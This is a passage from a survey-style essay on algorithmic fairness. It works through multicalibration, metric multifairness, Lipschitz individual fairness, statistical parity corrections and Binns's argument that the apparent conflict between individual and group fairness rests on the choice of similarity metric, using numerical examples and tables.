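They also explain why they prefer calibration to equal error rates. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, yet A's dry days had a forecast of 80% and B's dry days only 20%. The forecaster would therefore fail a requirement to treat all dry days alike, simply for not knowing in advance which days would be dry. The same objection applies to the inequality index.

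Multicalibration protects people only from unfairness that arises when a model learns from data. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, and therefore its members' ability to repay loans, an accurate predictor will reproduce the disadvantage. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases.

### Metric multifairness

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, applied the same idea to the similarity metric. They assume that nobody can write down the distance between every two people, but that a panel of experts can judge a random sample of pairs. Their requirement, metric multifairness, covers a collection C of sets of pairs. For every set S in C,

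average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where f(x) is the score between −1 and 1 that the model gives to person x, and τ is a small allowance.

This protects many individual pairs as well. If the pairs in S have an average distance of 0.02 and τ is 0.03, their scores differ by at most 0.05 on average. At least three quarters of the pairs must have scores within 0.2 of each other, since otherwise the average would be higher. This holds even if nobody knows beforehand that the pairs in S are similar.

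The protection depends on how fine the sets are. If C compares only whole racial groups, and their average credit records differ a lot, a lender could rank every unqualified member of one group above every qualified member of the other.

The number of expert judgements needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, and Kim and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without making its predictions nearly useless. Computation is again the harder problem. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers commonly assume, then no efficient algorithm works for every collection of sets. Kim and colleagues reported no experiments.

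They also suggest building group aims into the metric itself. A lender could combine credit scores with a second metric that treats people in the top percentiles of their respective groups as similar. The combined metric would include a judgement about how far to correct for group disadvantage, and its designers would have to defend that judgement.

### Average individual fairness

*Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) averages errors over decisions instead of people. Kearns and his co-authors point out that many people face a long series of similar decisions, such as pupils in New York who apply to several schools at once. Each person then has an individual error rate, which is the share of decisions about them that the system gets wrong.

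(α, β) average individual fairness requires all but a share β of people to have error rates within α of some common value. If the common value is 10%, α is 2 percentage points and β is 5%, then at least 95% of people must have error rates between 8% and 12%. With enough data, the guarantee extends to new people and to new decisions of the same kind.

The training data must include many people and many decisions, with the correct answer for every combination. For 1,000 people and 50 decisions, that means 50,000 correct answers. The algorithm also relies on an ordinary learning method to solve a long series of prediction problems.

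An individual can understand this promise, but it has weaknesses. If some people are harder to predict than others, a system can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the easy cases. Tossing a coin for everyone also satisfies the definition. The average counts all mistakes equally, so a wrong refusal from the school a pupil most wanted counts no more than one from a school the pupil hardly cared about. People who face a decision only once get no useful guarantee.

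### Do groups of one give individual fairness?

These notions suggest that individual fairness might be group fairness for very small groups. Whether shrinking the groups to single people produces individual fairness depends on which statistic is compared across groups.

The between-group part of the inequality index never shrinks when groups are split into smaller ones, and it equals the total when each group has one person. Requiring it to be zero in that case means requiring equal benefits for everyone. As the cutoff of 65 showed, this is not the same as treating similar people similarly.

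Statistical parity for groups of one requires everybody to have the same chance of acceptance, so the institution has to hold a lottery. The version that Kearns and colleagues use for subgroups weights each group's disparity by the group's share of the population, which can leave individuals unprotected. One person in a town of 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001, so a limit of γ = 0.01 on the weighted disparity permits any treatment of that person.

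If error rates are equal even for groups of one, all qualified people have the same chance of acceptance as one another, and so do all unqualified people. This is a kind of individual fairness, and Kearns and colleagues link it to an earlier definition based on merit. But two nearly identical people may still get very different chances if one is just qualified and the other just misses. The institution also has to know who is qualified, or make strong assumptions about it. Without such knowledge, any imperfect rule that doesn't use randomness is unfair to the subgroup of people it gets wrong.

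Multicalibration comes closer to covering both individuals and groups. Applied to single people, it requires each prediction to be within α of the person's true probability. If the distance between two people is the difference between their true probabilities, their predictions can differ by at most that distance plus 2α, which is the Lipschitz condition with a small allowance. But this requires almost perfect predictions, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider unattainable from a small sample. The calibration measures in common use do not provide this guarantee for individuals because, as *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, they need not hold for any particular input.

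Metric multifairness yields individual fairness when each set contains a single pair, because the formula then becomes the Lipschitz condition with an allowance of τ. This result depends on the similarity metric already in the definition, because shrinking the groups does not determine who is similar to whom.

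## Can both requirements be met at once, and how much of each survives when they conflict?

An institution can always satisfy both requirements by ignoring what it knows about people and giving everyone the same chance of acceptance. It can accept everyone, refuse everyone, or hold a lottery with equal odds. Every group then has the same expected acceptance rate. As Dwork and colleagues note, such a rule also satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any similarity metric, because any two people's chances differ by zero.

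These solutions are rarely useful. A bank that lends by lottery lends to some people it could have recognised as unable to repay and turns away others who would have repaid. These solutions can also be unfair. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, repeat the philosopher Will Fleisher's point that a model can satisfy individual fairness by giving everyone the same outcome and still be clearly unfair, as a court would be if it jailed every defendant.

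What matters, then, is how far a rule can meet both requirements while still telling strong applicants from weak ones.

### How large a gap can individual fairness leave?

Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates under any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The limit is the earthmover distance between the groups. Imagine each group as a pile of earth, spread out according to how many of its members have each set of qualifications. Both piles weigh one unit. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels under the similarity metric. With K = 1,

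|acceptance rate in A − acceptance rate in B| ≤ earthmover distance between A and B

Suppose applicants have one of two levels of qualification, which the metric puts 0.4 apart. In group A, 70% are at the higher level, and in group B, 30% are. Turning A's distribution into B's means moving 40% of the people down one level, which takes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 units of work. So under any rule that satisfies the condition, the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 16 percentage points. A rule that accepts people at the higher level with probability 0.7 and people at the lower level with probability 0.3 reaches this limit, with acceptance rates of 58% for A and 42% for B.

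We can prove that no rule exceeds the limit by pairing each person in A with someone in B, so that 60% of the pairs share a level and the other 40% match a higher-level person from A with a lower-level person from B. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of two paired people can differ by at most the distance between them, which is 0 for the first kind of pair and 0.4 for the second. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is at most 0.16. Any pairing gives a valid limit, and the earthmover distance is the lowest of these limits. Dwork and colleagues also showed that some rule always reaches that lowest limit, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart.

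Among the ten applicants, each one in B is 0.2 below a counterpart in A, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. The rule that accepts people with probability (score − 40)/50 leaves a 20-point gap, which is therefore the largest possible under any rule that satisfies the condition with K = 1.

The limit also applies to decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as which of several advertisements to show. Dwork and colleagues also considered a stricter version of individual fairness, which compares the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference, so that a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling. The limit still holds for this version, but they left open how closely a rule can approach it.

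This theorem implies that every Lipschitz rule comes close to statistical parity when the earthmover distance is small. When the distance is large, some Lipschitz rules leave a large gap, but others may leave a small one or none. A lottery always provides both kinds of fairness, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to take the theorem to mean that two groups with very different characteristics cannot have both.

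In the two-level example, the gap is 0.4 times the difference between the chances at the two levels. An advantage of 40 percentage points for the higher level leaves a gap of 16 points, and halving the advantage reduces the gap to 8 points. The institution can make the gap as small as it likes, but only by giving less weight to qualifications.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called "fair affirmative action" for institutions that want full parity without giving up on selection. It keeps parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups.

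Simply dropping all comparisons between groups would be risky. The Lipschitz condition within B limits how much the chances of B's members may differ, but not in which direction, so a hostile institution could favour B's weaker applicants. The procedure prevents this by tying the treatment of each member of B to that of similar people in A:

1. Give each member of B a set of partners in A, with a probability for each partner. Taken together, the partners must represent the whole of A evenly, and similar members of B must have similar partners. Among the arrangements that meet these conditions, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their partners.
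2. Find the best Lipschitz rule for A alone, counting the institution's losses on members of B as well as A. Each member of B then gets the average treatment of their partners.

The acceptance rates come out equal because B inherits the treatment of an even sample of A. (The procedure can also allow a small tolerance.)

In the two-level example, the best arrangement gives higher-level members of B a higher-level partner 98% of the time, and lower-level members one 58% of the time. The first figure can't be 100%, because the second would then be 57%, and the distance of 0.4 allows a difference of at most 40 points. If the rule for A accepts the two levels with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the results are as follows.

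| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at the higher level | 70% | 69% |
| Chance at the lower level | 30% | 53% |
| Acceptance rate | 58% | 58% |

Almost all of the unequal treatment occurs at the lower level, where a member of B has a 53% chance and an equally qualified member of A has a 30% chance. At the higher level, being in A or B makes hardly any difference.

Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of unfairness. For each member of B, the excess is the largest amount by which the difference in chances between that member and anyone in A exceeds the distance between the two. The average excess over B cannot be larger than the average distance between people and their partners, which is about 0.165 here, or 16.5 percentage points. The example reaches that limit. The limit applies only to the average, however, and the excess here is less than 1 percentage point for B's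 higher-level members and 23 points for the rest.

They give two reasons for relaxing comparisons between groups rather than within them. First, preferential treatment means treating members of different groups differently. Second, information comparing a member of A with a member of B may be less reliable than information comparing two members of the same group.

As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues describe changing the metric to bring the two groups close together. The strongest members of B would then count as similar to the strongest members of A, on the view that the original metric misses potential that B's members had fewer resources to develop. Under the new metric, the ordinary Lipschitz condition already brings the groups close to parity. The procedure assumes that the groups don't overlap, and they left open how to help several overlapping groups at once, such as women and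 members of a racial minority.

### The most accurate way to equalise scores

Xu and Strohmer study a narrower problem, in which an institution wants to use each person's group to correct a model's existing scores so that they have the same distribution in every group. Among all such corrections, Xu and Strohmer look for the one with the smallest average squared change in the scores.

The solution uses the Wasserstein distance, a version of the earthmover distance, in a form that squares how far each bit of earth travels, so long moves count for more. The Wasserstein barycenter of several groups is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the groups' own distributions, weighted by group size. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) had shown that when a model predicts a number, the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity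 follow this distribution.

The barycenter is easy to calculate when each person has a single score. Each person is ranked within their group and receives the average of the groups' scores at that rank. For the ten applicants, the top scores of 90 in A and 80 in B both become 85, and the second-best scores of 80 and 70 both become 75. Everyone in A loses five points and everyone in B gains five. If the institution then applies a single cutoff of 70 to the corrected scores, it accepts the top two from each group.

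So this correction does treat similar people similarly in the sense that Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity, where two people are alike if they hold similar positions within their own groups. Their definition of individual fairness instead uses absolute similarity, which compares people's positions in the population as a whole. The second-best applicants in A and B are alike in the relative sense, although one scored 80 and the other 70. In the absolute sense, the one who scored 70 is like the third-best applicant in the other group, who had the same score.

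Xu and Strohmer study the most accurate form of parity because they think it avoids two of Dwork and colleagues' objections to parity. An institution that wants accuracy has to select carefully in every group, however small, so it cannot fill a quota with careless or malicious choices. If full parity reduces accuracy too much, the institution can choose a partial correction instead.

The first of these arguments depends on the quality of the original scores. The correction stays as close as possible to the model's predictions, which may be far from the truth, and it preserves the order of scores within each group. In Dwork and colleagues' example of an organisation that selects for economics, the corrected scores would still put the wrong members of the minority first. Xu and Strohmer also don't claim to have answered the third objection, that parity for a whole group can hide unequal treatment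 of its subgroups.

### Why this correction breaks every Lipschitz condition

After the correction, the two applicants who originally scored 70 have scores of 65 (the one from A) and 75 (the one from B). This violates the Lipschitz condition, which allows no difference between applicants with the same original score, whatever the value of K.

A partial correction has the same defect. Xu and Strohmer draw on their earlier work to describe the whole Pareto frontier between accuracy and parity. At each point on the frontier, everyone's score moves the same fraction of the way towards the fully corrected score. If that fraction is a tenth, the two applicants end up with 69.5 and 70.5, a difference of one point where the Lipschitz condition allows none. Only the point where the institution leaves the scores unchanged satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

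This result, their main theorem on incompatibility, assumes that the original scores don't already satisfy parity, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. It also assumes that the correction must cover every possible score in every group, even scores that no member of the group currently has.

The second assumption guarantees a score at which we can compare the two groups' corrections. Without it, the conclusion can fail. Suppose two groups are the same size, with scores spread evenly from 60 to 90 in A and from 10 to 40 in B. The correction takes 25 points from everyone in A and gives 25 to everyone in B. No member of A has the same score as a member of B, so the correction never separates two identical people. The closest two people from different groups have scores of 60 in A and 40 in B. The correction changes their scores to 35 and 65, which widens the gap from 20 points to 30.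 It therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1.5, even though it reverses the order of these two people.

Xu and Strohmer defend the second assumption on practical grounds, because a system should be able to give a fair prediction for anyone who turns up. That seems reasonable. If someone in A with a score of 30 applies next year, the correction will change that score to 5, while someone in B with the same score will get 55.

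Xu and Strohmer show that adding noise to the corrected scores does not help satisfy the Lipschitz condition, although randomness often does in other settings, as when a lottery replaces a sharp cutoff. If the noise averages zero, the two applicants who scored 70 still have expected scores of 65 and 75. If the noise has the same distribution for both applicants, their score distributions have the same shape but are ten points apart, so they differ under any measure of distance between distributions.

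This applies only to noise added to the most accurate correction. An institution could satisfy both requirements by giving everyone a score drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever their original score, but that would again be a lottery. Xu and Strohmer add that the most accurate correction involves no randomness when scores are smoothly spread. It may need some randomness when many people share exactly the same score.

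### Useful rules that meet both requirements

Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite this theorem for the claim that individual and group fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases, but the theorem is narrower than that. It applies to the most accurate correction and the rest of the frontier, and leaves open what less accurate rules can do. Xu and Strohmer called their subject "optimal statistical parity" in the first version, from January 2024, and "utility-optimized statistical parity" in the November 2026 revision, which makes the scope clearer.

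The survey by Benítez-Peña and colleagues also gives a short version of the argument. From the correction that changes the predictions least, it infers that any way of reaching parity must give different outcomes to people from different groups who have the same prediction. A lottery is a counterexample, because it reaches parity by giving everyone the same chance, and so are some rules that select quite well.

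Suppose an employer has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Half of the applicants in each group pass a practical test, and 70 applicants in A and 30 in B hold a certificate. Within each group, certificate holders are as likely as other applicants to pass the test. An applicant's chance of doing the job well is 20%, plus 20 percentage points for passing the test and 40 points for holding the certificate.

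| Rule | Acceptance rates in A and B | Share of those accepted who would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone with the certificate | 70%, 30% | 70% |
| Accept the 50 most promising from each group | 50%, 50% | 66% |
| Accept everyone who passed the test | 50%, 50% | 60% |
| Hold a lottery | 50%, 50% | 50% |

Taking the 50 most promising applicants from each group is the most accurate way to reach parity, but it has the flaw that the theorem describes. It accepts every applicant in B who holds the certificate but failed the test, and fewer than half of such applicants in A. Accepting everyone who passed the test avoids this flaw. That rule satisfies parity exactly and, if the metric puts a pass and a fail at distance 1, also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1. Its accuracy is six percentage points lower than that of the most accurate parity rule and ten points higher than that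 of a lottery.

The rule rejects people who have only the certificate, whose chance of doing well is 60%, and accepts people who have only passed the test, whose chance is 40%. Someone with a different metric, in which similarity depends only on the chance of doing well, could object that this is unfair.

The survey's claim is much closer to true when the institution has only one score for each person. If group A outscores group B at every rank, and a higher score may never lower anyone's chance, then a rule that satisfies both requirements has to ignore the score, as it did for the ten applicants. An institution has more freedom if it knows several relevant traits of each person, some of which are equally common in both groups.

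### How much parity does the looser requirement allow?

Xu and Strohmer got further with the looser (ε, δ) requirement, that people closer than ε receive outcomes closer than δ. Let L be the largest number of points by which the full correction changes anyone's score. Two people who start less than ε apart can each move by at most L, so they end up less than ε + 2L apart. The full correction therefore satisfies the requirement whenever

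ε + 2L ≤ δ

If δ is too small for that, a partial correction may still qualify. The share of the full correction that Xu and Strohmer's result guarantees is

(δ − ε) / (2L)

up to a maximum of 100%. (Their own formula for the frontier is harder to use, because the paper defines the symbol V as an average squared loss but then treats it as the square root of one.)

Take two groups of equal size whose scores have the same spread, with means of 60 and 50. The full correction moves everyone by 5 points, so L = 5. Suppose ε = 2. With δ = 12, the institution can apply the full correction, because 2 + 10 = 12. With δ = 8, the guaranteed share is (8 − 2)/10, or 60%. Everyone then moves by 3 points, and the means become 57 and 53, a gap of 4 points. With δ = 2, the result allows no correction.

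In general, the formula gives a sufficient condition, so a larger correction might also pass. But Xu and Strohmer show that the condition cannot be loosened for groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread and different means. The example shows why. Someone in B who scores almost 2 points more than someone in A ends up almost 8 points ahead after 60% of the correction, and any more correction would put them more than 8 ahead.

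That is the most parity available on the frontier, but the institution can get more by giving up more accuracy. It can shift the scores and also compress them towards the middle of each group. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points in each group.

| Correction | Remaining gap between the means | Limit on the difference between people who started less than 2 apart | Average squared change |
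|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% of the full correction | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Full correction | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| Full correction, with the spread cut by a third | 0 | 8 | 36 |
| Everyone gets 55 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

The fourth row satisfies both full parity and the stricter limit of 8, and it preserves the order of people within each group. Its average squared change is four times that of the partial correction. Early steps along the frontier add less to this average than later ones, since making 60% of the correction produces only 36% of the full correction's average squared change.

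Compression helps only when the score is the outcome, as with an insurance premium or a salary. If the institution instead accepts the people with the highest corrected scores, the third and fourth rows lead to the same decisions. People whose scores differ by a fraction of a point can still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, so (ε, δ) fairness in the scores does not guarantee it in yes-or-no decisions based on them.

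Individual fairness is about people, and a model's scores may already exaggerate the differences between them. Xu and Strohmer therefore extended the result from the scores alone to the model and the correction together. If the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant K, people closer than ε get scores less than Kε apart, and after the full correction their scores are less than Kε + 2L apart. So a model with a smaller K leaves more room for the changes that parity requires.

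### Who bears a partial correction?

Along Xu and Strohmer's frontier, a partial correction closes the same share of the gap between groups at every rank. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) shows that this follows from how Xu and Strohmer measure the gap. The paper limits how far two groups' predictions may differ and finds the most accurate predictions within that limit. It does this for three measures of the difference, and each gives a different kind of correction.

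If the limit applies to the root-mean-square gap across ranks, which is the Wasserstein distance that Xu and Strohmer use, the best correction shrinks every gap by the same factor. If it applies to the average gap, the best correction takes the same number of points off every gap and closes any gap smaller than that. If it applies to the largest gap, the correction reduces only the gaps that exceed the limit.

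The choice affects individual fairness because the guarantee depends on the largest change to anyone's score. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 2 points among their lowest scorers, 6 points in the middle and 10 points at the top, with a third of people in each band. Suppose also that δ − ε is 4, so no one's score may change by more than 2 points and no gap may shrink by more than 4.

| Measure that the institution limits | Gaps after the correction | Average gap |
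|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square gap | 1.2, 3.6, 6 | 3.6 |
| Average gap | 0, 2, 6 | 2.7 |
| Largest gap | 2, 6, 6 | 4.7 |

For the same individual guarantee, subtracting a fixed amount from every gap removes more of the average difference than shrinking every gap proportionally. It also changes the scores more, so it reduces accuracy more. Limiting the largest gap corrects only the top scorers in B. Wang and colleagues don't discuss individual fairness, but their formulas show that "60% of the correction" can mean quite different treatment for particular people.

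### Results on real data

Xu and Strohmer applied their results to two datasets. LSAC has records of 20,454 law students, whose grades the models had to predict. The groups were white and non-white students. CRIME covers 1,994 American communities in the 1990s, and the models had to predict the number of crimes per 100,000 people. The groups were communities where more than 30% of residents were African American and all other communities. In a third test, the models predicted 11 quantities at once for each community, including house prices, rents and crime. The researchers used linear regression and a small neural network in each test, and estimated L, the largest change that the full correction could make to a prediction.

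| Task | L for linear regression | L for the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| LSAC | 0.959 | 1.265 |
| CRIME | 1.045 | 1.385 |
| CRIME, 11 quantities | 3.396 | 5.765 |

(One caption in the paper gives 1.250 instead of 1.265.) To guarantee that full parity is compatible with (ε, δ) individual fairness, δ must exceed ε by twice these amounts, which is 1.918 for linear regression on LSAC. The neural networks required a gap about a third larger than linear regression did when predicting a single quantity, and 70% larger when predicting 11 quantities.

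Xu and Strohmer then set δ − ε to 30%, 60% and 90% of the amount needed for full parity, and reported that the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the frontier satisfied individual fairness. The formula guarantees this match. They didn't count how many similar people ended up far apart, and they chose δ based on the size of the correction, not on how large a difference between similar students or communities would be acceptable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much parity would survive a realistic individual requirement.

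Linear regression also allows a guarantee for the model and the correction together. On LSAC, the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 0.1265. Two students less than 1 apart in their recorded characteristics therefore get predictions less than 0.13 apart before the correction, and less than about 1.28 apart after 60% of the correction is applied. Nearly all of the permitted difference comes from the correction. On CRIME, where K is 1.0297, the same calculation gives a limit of about 2.28, and the model accounts for almost half of it.

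The guarantees are probably very cautious. Xu and Strohmer estimated L by adding the largest shift in any group's mean to the largest change that stretching or compressing the scores could make to the most extreme prediction. Few people, if any, would see a change that large. For linear regression on LSAC, they put V at 0.0739. The typical change was therefore about 0.07 or about 0.27, depending on which of V's two meanings applies, and both are far below 0.959. Most pairs of similar students would end up much closer together than the guaranteed limit, although individual fairness has to hold for every pair.

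In a 2022 thesis experiment described by Wu and colleagues, Wanying Zhou measured how much individual fairness was lost when a standard method altered the data to bring groups closer to parity. The experiment used the Adult income dataset, with groups defined by sex or race. Individual fairness fell more when the Wasserstein distance between the groups' characteristics was larger. For the same distance, it was more likely to fall when the groups differed in their means than in their spread.

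If one group has a higher mean, the correction separates similar members of the two groups at every level. If the means are equal but one group is more spread out, the correction hardly moves people near the middle and makes large changes only to the few at the extremes. An average over many people will then show little harm. But Xu and Strohmer's guarantee depends on the largest change, so by their standard a difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means.

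## Is the conflict one of principle or only of measurement?

Binns argues that individual and group fairness serve the same moral principles. He thinks the real disagreement is about the similarity metric, which the theorems about the two requirements take as given. In his view, the requirements seem to conflict only because people apply them without first saying what they think caused the differences between groups.

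In his opening example, an employer finds that a hiring model favours men and corrects it. A man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews and he did not. His complaint, which seems to force the employer to choose between fairness to him and fairness to women, assumes that the same qualifications mean the same thing for both sexes. If women had to overcome more to get them, he and the women were not similar in the way that matters.

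### Consistency and egalitarianism

Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, the rule that like cases deserve like treatment, while group fairness seems to rest on egalitarianism. Binns concentrates on luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are unjust when they result from brute luck. For example, a student whose parents could not afford test coaching has had bad luck, unlike a student who chose not to study.

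Binns argues that consistency and egalitarianism need each other. Consistency can't guide decisions until someone says which features make two cases alike, and why race or sex should not be among them. Egalitarianism provides a reason to discount whatever people are not responsible for. In turn, an institution that removes luck from its decisions achieves a form of consistency, because it treats people alike when their choices and efforts were alike.

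A similarity metric contains moral judgements. Suppose two candidates get the same exam score, but one sat the exam in a second language. An institution might count them as equals, or count the second-language speaker as the stronger candidate because that score reflects more ability or effort. The principle of treating similar people similarly does not favour either metric.

Binns argues that individual fairness does not judge people as individuals any more than group measures do. Justice in the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, requires a decision-maker to look at each person's circumstances, including ones that no rule anticipated. A model cannot do this, because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. If an applicant's grades fell while she was nursing a dying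 parent, she gets the same score as anyone else with those grades, unless the data record the reason. Binns concludes that people who object to all generalisation have a reason to reject such models altogether, but no reason to prefer individual measures to group ones.

### How 1500 can equal 1600

Binns's main example is a college whose applicants from group A have lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, than those from group B. If the admissions panel concludes that members of A face adversity that lowers their scores by 100 points on average, it can count an applicant from A who scored 1500 as similar to one from B who scored 1600.

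Let s(x) be a person's score, and let the adjusted score t(x) be s(x) + 100 for members of A and s(x) for members of B. The panel replaces the distance |s(x) − s(y)| with |t(x) − t(y)|. The distance between a member of A who scored 1500 and a member of B who scored 1600 falls from 100 to zero, so the Lipschitz condition now requires them to have the same chance of admission. A rule that ignores group membership and gives better chances to higher raw scores would have looked consistent under the old metric, but it violates individual fairness under the new one.

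If group A's scores trail group B's by exactly 100 points at every rank, adding 100 points to each of A's scores gives both groups the same distribution. Any rule that uses only the adjusted scores then satisfies statistical parity without a separate constraint. The adjustment turns a concern about groups into a metric for comparing individuals. Dwork and colleagues suggested that colleges might add points in this way.

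The panel might instead conclude that the gap results from personal choices, for instance because members of B study harder. It could then compare raw scores, or it could require equal calibration, meaning that a given prediction is equally reliable in both groups. Binns sets out the options like this:

| What explains the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance between raw scores | Equal calibration |
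| Unjust structures | Distance between adjusted scores | Statistical parity |

The familiar conflict is between statistical parity, a group measure, and an individual metric that uses raw scores, which are in different rows of the table. An individual metric that uses adjusted scores can also conflict with equal calibration, but there the individual and group measures have swapped rows. Two group measures can conflict because they are in different rows, as they did over COMPAS.

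In a second example from Binns, a bank's records show women repaying less reliably than men. If clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, the bank could correct for this with a group measure or an adjusted metric. Either way, some men could complain that they had lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. Individual fairness is supposed to prevent that complaint, but it no longer does once the bank adjusts the metric for unjust structures.

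### What recorded scores say about ability

Binns's two explanations correspond to a distinction that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian draw in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They separate the qualities on which an institution would like to base a decision, which they call the construct space, from the features it can observe. A college may care about grit, for example, but see only the answers to a survey about it. The decisions form a third space.

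Since nobody can observe the construct space, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- **What you see is what you get.** For every pair of people, the recorded distance is within a small error δ of the true distance.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities, so the earthmover distance between them is close to zero.

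The "what you see is what you get" assumption supports individual measures, because if recorded distances between people differ from true ones by at most a small error δ, a rule that respects recorded distances also respects true ones. If outcomes preserve recorded distances to within an error δ′, two people whose true distance is at most ε receive outcomes no more than ε + δ + δ′ apart. For example, if ε is 0.05, δ is 0.02 and δ′ is 0.03, the limit is 0.10. The "we're all equal" assumption supports group measures, because under it a rule that gives every group the same distribution of outcomes leaves the groups in the same position relative to each other as their true qualities do. Friedler and colleagues call this non-discrimination.

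A fairness measure can do harm when its assumption is false. If the groups really differ, equalising their outcomes gives the better-performing group worse decisions than its abilities warrant. If the records understate one group's abilities, treating people with similar records similarly repeats that error in decisions about the group. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both assumptions can also be false. For example, if a test shows a gap of 100 points and the real gap is 40, raw scores place the lower-scoring group 60 points too low relative to the other group, and equalising the groups places it 40 points too high.

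"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups now differ in ability but hold that the college should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from circumstances such as bad schools. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both claims because the mathematics is the same. But the justifications differ, because better data could refute the factual claim but not the moral one.

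Friedler and colleagues connected their assumptions to the distinction between individual and group fairness, although Binns says they did not. They concluded that only individual measures work if the records are accurate ("what you see is what you get"), and only group measures work if the records are biased. Binns reaches a different conclusion because he defines individual fairness differently. Friedler and colleagues' individual measures use the recorded distances, whereas Binns allows the institution to correct the distances first.

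### Does adjusting the metric remove the conflict?

An adjusted metric is consistent with statistical parity only if the adjustment accounts for the whole gap. Suppose group A trails group B by 150 points at every rank and the panel attributes 100 of them to injustice. The adjusted scores still differ by 50 points, so admitting people by adjusted score can leave unequal acceptance rates. Binns says that parity is appropriate when disadvantage fully explains the gap.

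Mendez and Kampik also regard the two requirements as complementary. In an earlier version of their work, *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025), they explain that group fairness concerns attributes that should be irrelevant to a decision, while individual fairness concerns attributes that are relevant. This distinction is helpful, but acceptance rates can differ between groups even when the attribute that defines them is irrelevant. In their loan example, two of the three people in each group have the essential quality. If only one person in the second group had it, accepting exactly those with the quality would give rates of 67% and 33%.

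Satisfying one of the two measures in a row of Binns's table also does not guarantee satisfying the other. Among the ten applicants, 60% of A and 40% of B would do well. A model that predicts a 60% chance of success for everyone in A and 40% for everyone in B is equally calibrated for both groups, but it gives different predictions to the two applicants who scored 70, who are identical by raw score. An institution may therefore still have to choose between measures after it has settled why the groups differ.

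A uniform adjustment can also misjudge the people it is meant to help. Suppose bad schools lowered the scores of half of group A by 200 points each and did not affect the other half. The average loss is 100 points, so the panel adds 100 to everyone in A. One applicant went to a bad school, scored 1400, and now counts as 1500. Another went to a good school, scored 1600, and now counts as 1700. By the panel's own reasoning, the two are equals because the first would have scored 1600 without the bad school, but they remain 200 points apart. A member of B who went to one of the bad schools gets no correction.

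This is a measurement problem that better data could solve. A college that knew which schools its applicants had attended could adjust for the school instead of the group. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that researchers have made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

### Correcting the whole dataset

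Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) use causal reasoning to reach a conclusion similar to Binns's in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They use the idea, from earlier work by Bothmann and others, of a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. The groups have equal base rates in that world, so statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity can all hold at once. Individual fairness also holds, provided that similarity is judged by what people would be like in that world.

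To approximate this world, one of their methods ranks the members of the protected group on a feature, such as debt ratio, and replaces each member's value with the value at the same rank in the other group. It repeats this for every feature and outcome that group membership is assumed to affect.

Leininger and colleagues tested it on 83,808 home loan applications in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Each row of the table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

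| Measure | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.9 | 2.5 |

The model ranked applicants almost equally well on both versions of the data. But the correction changes the outcomes used for testing as well as training, so the small gaps between groups mainly confirm that the correction made the groups alike. The outcome was also loan approval rather than repayment, so the experiment cannot show what effects the new decisions would have in practice.

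Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates by assuming that the real-world differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. They also allow a variant in which some effects of group membership count as legitimate, but someone then has to decide which ones. If discrimination has left Black applicants with more debt, a bank might ignore the extra debt because it is unjust, or count it because it makes repayment harder. Ignoring it means judging applicants by the lower debt they would have had without discrimination, although they have to repay the loan with their actual debt. The conflict is then about which causes to remove rather than which fairness measure to use.

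### Accurate fairness

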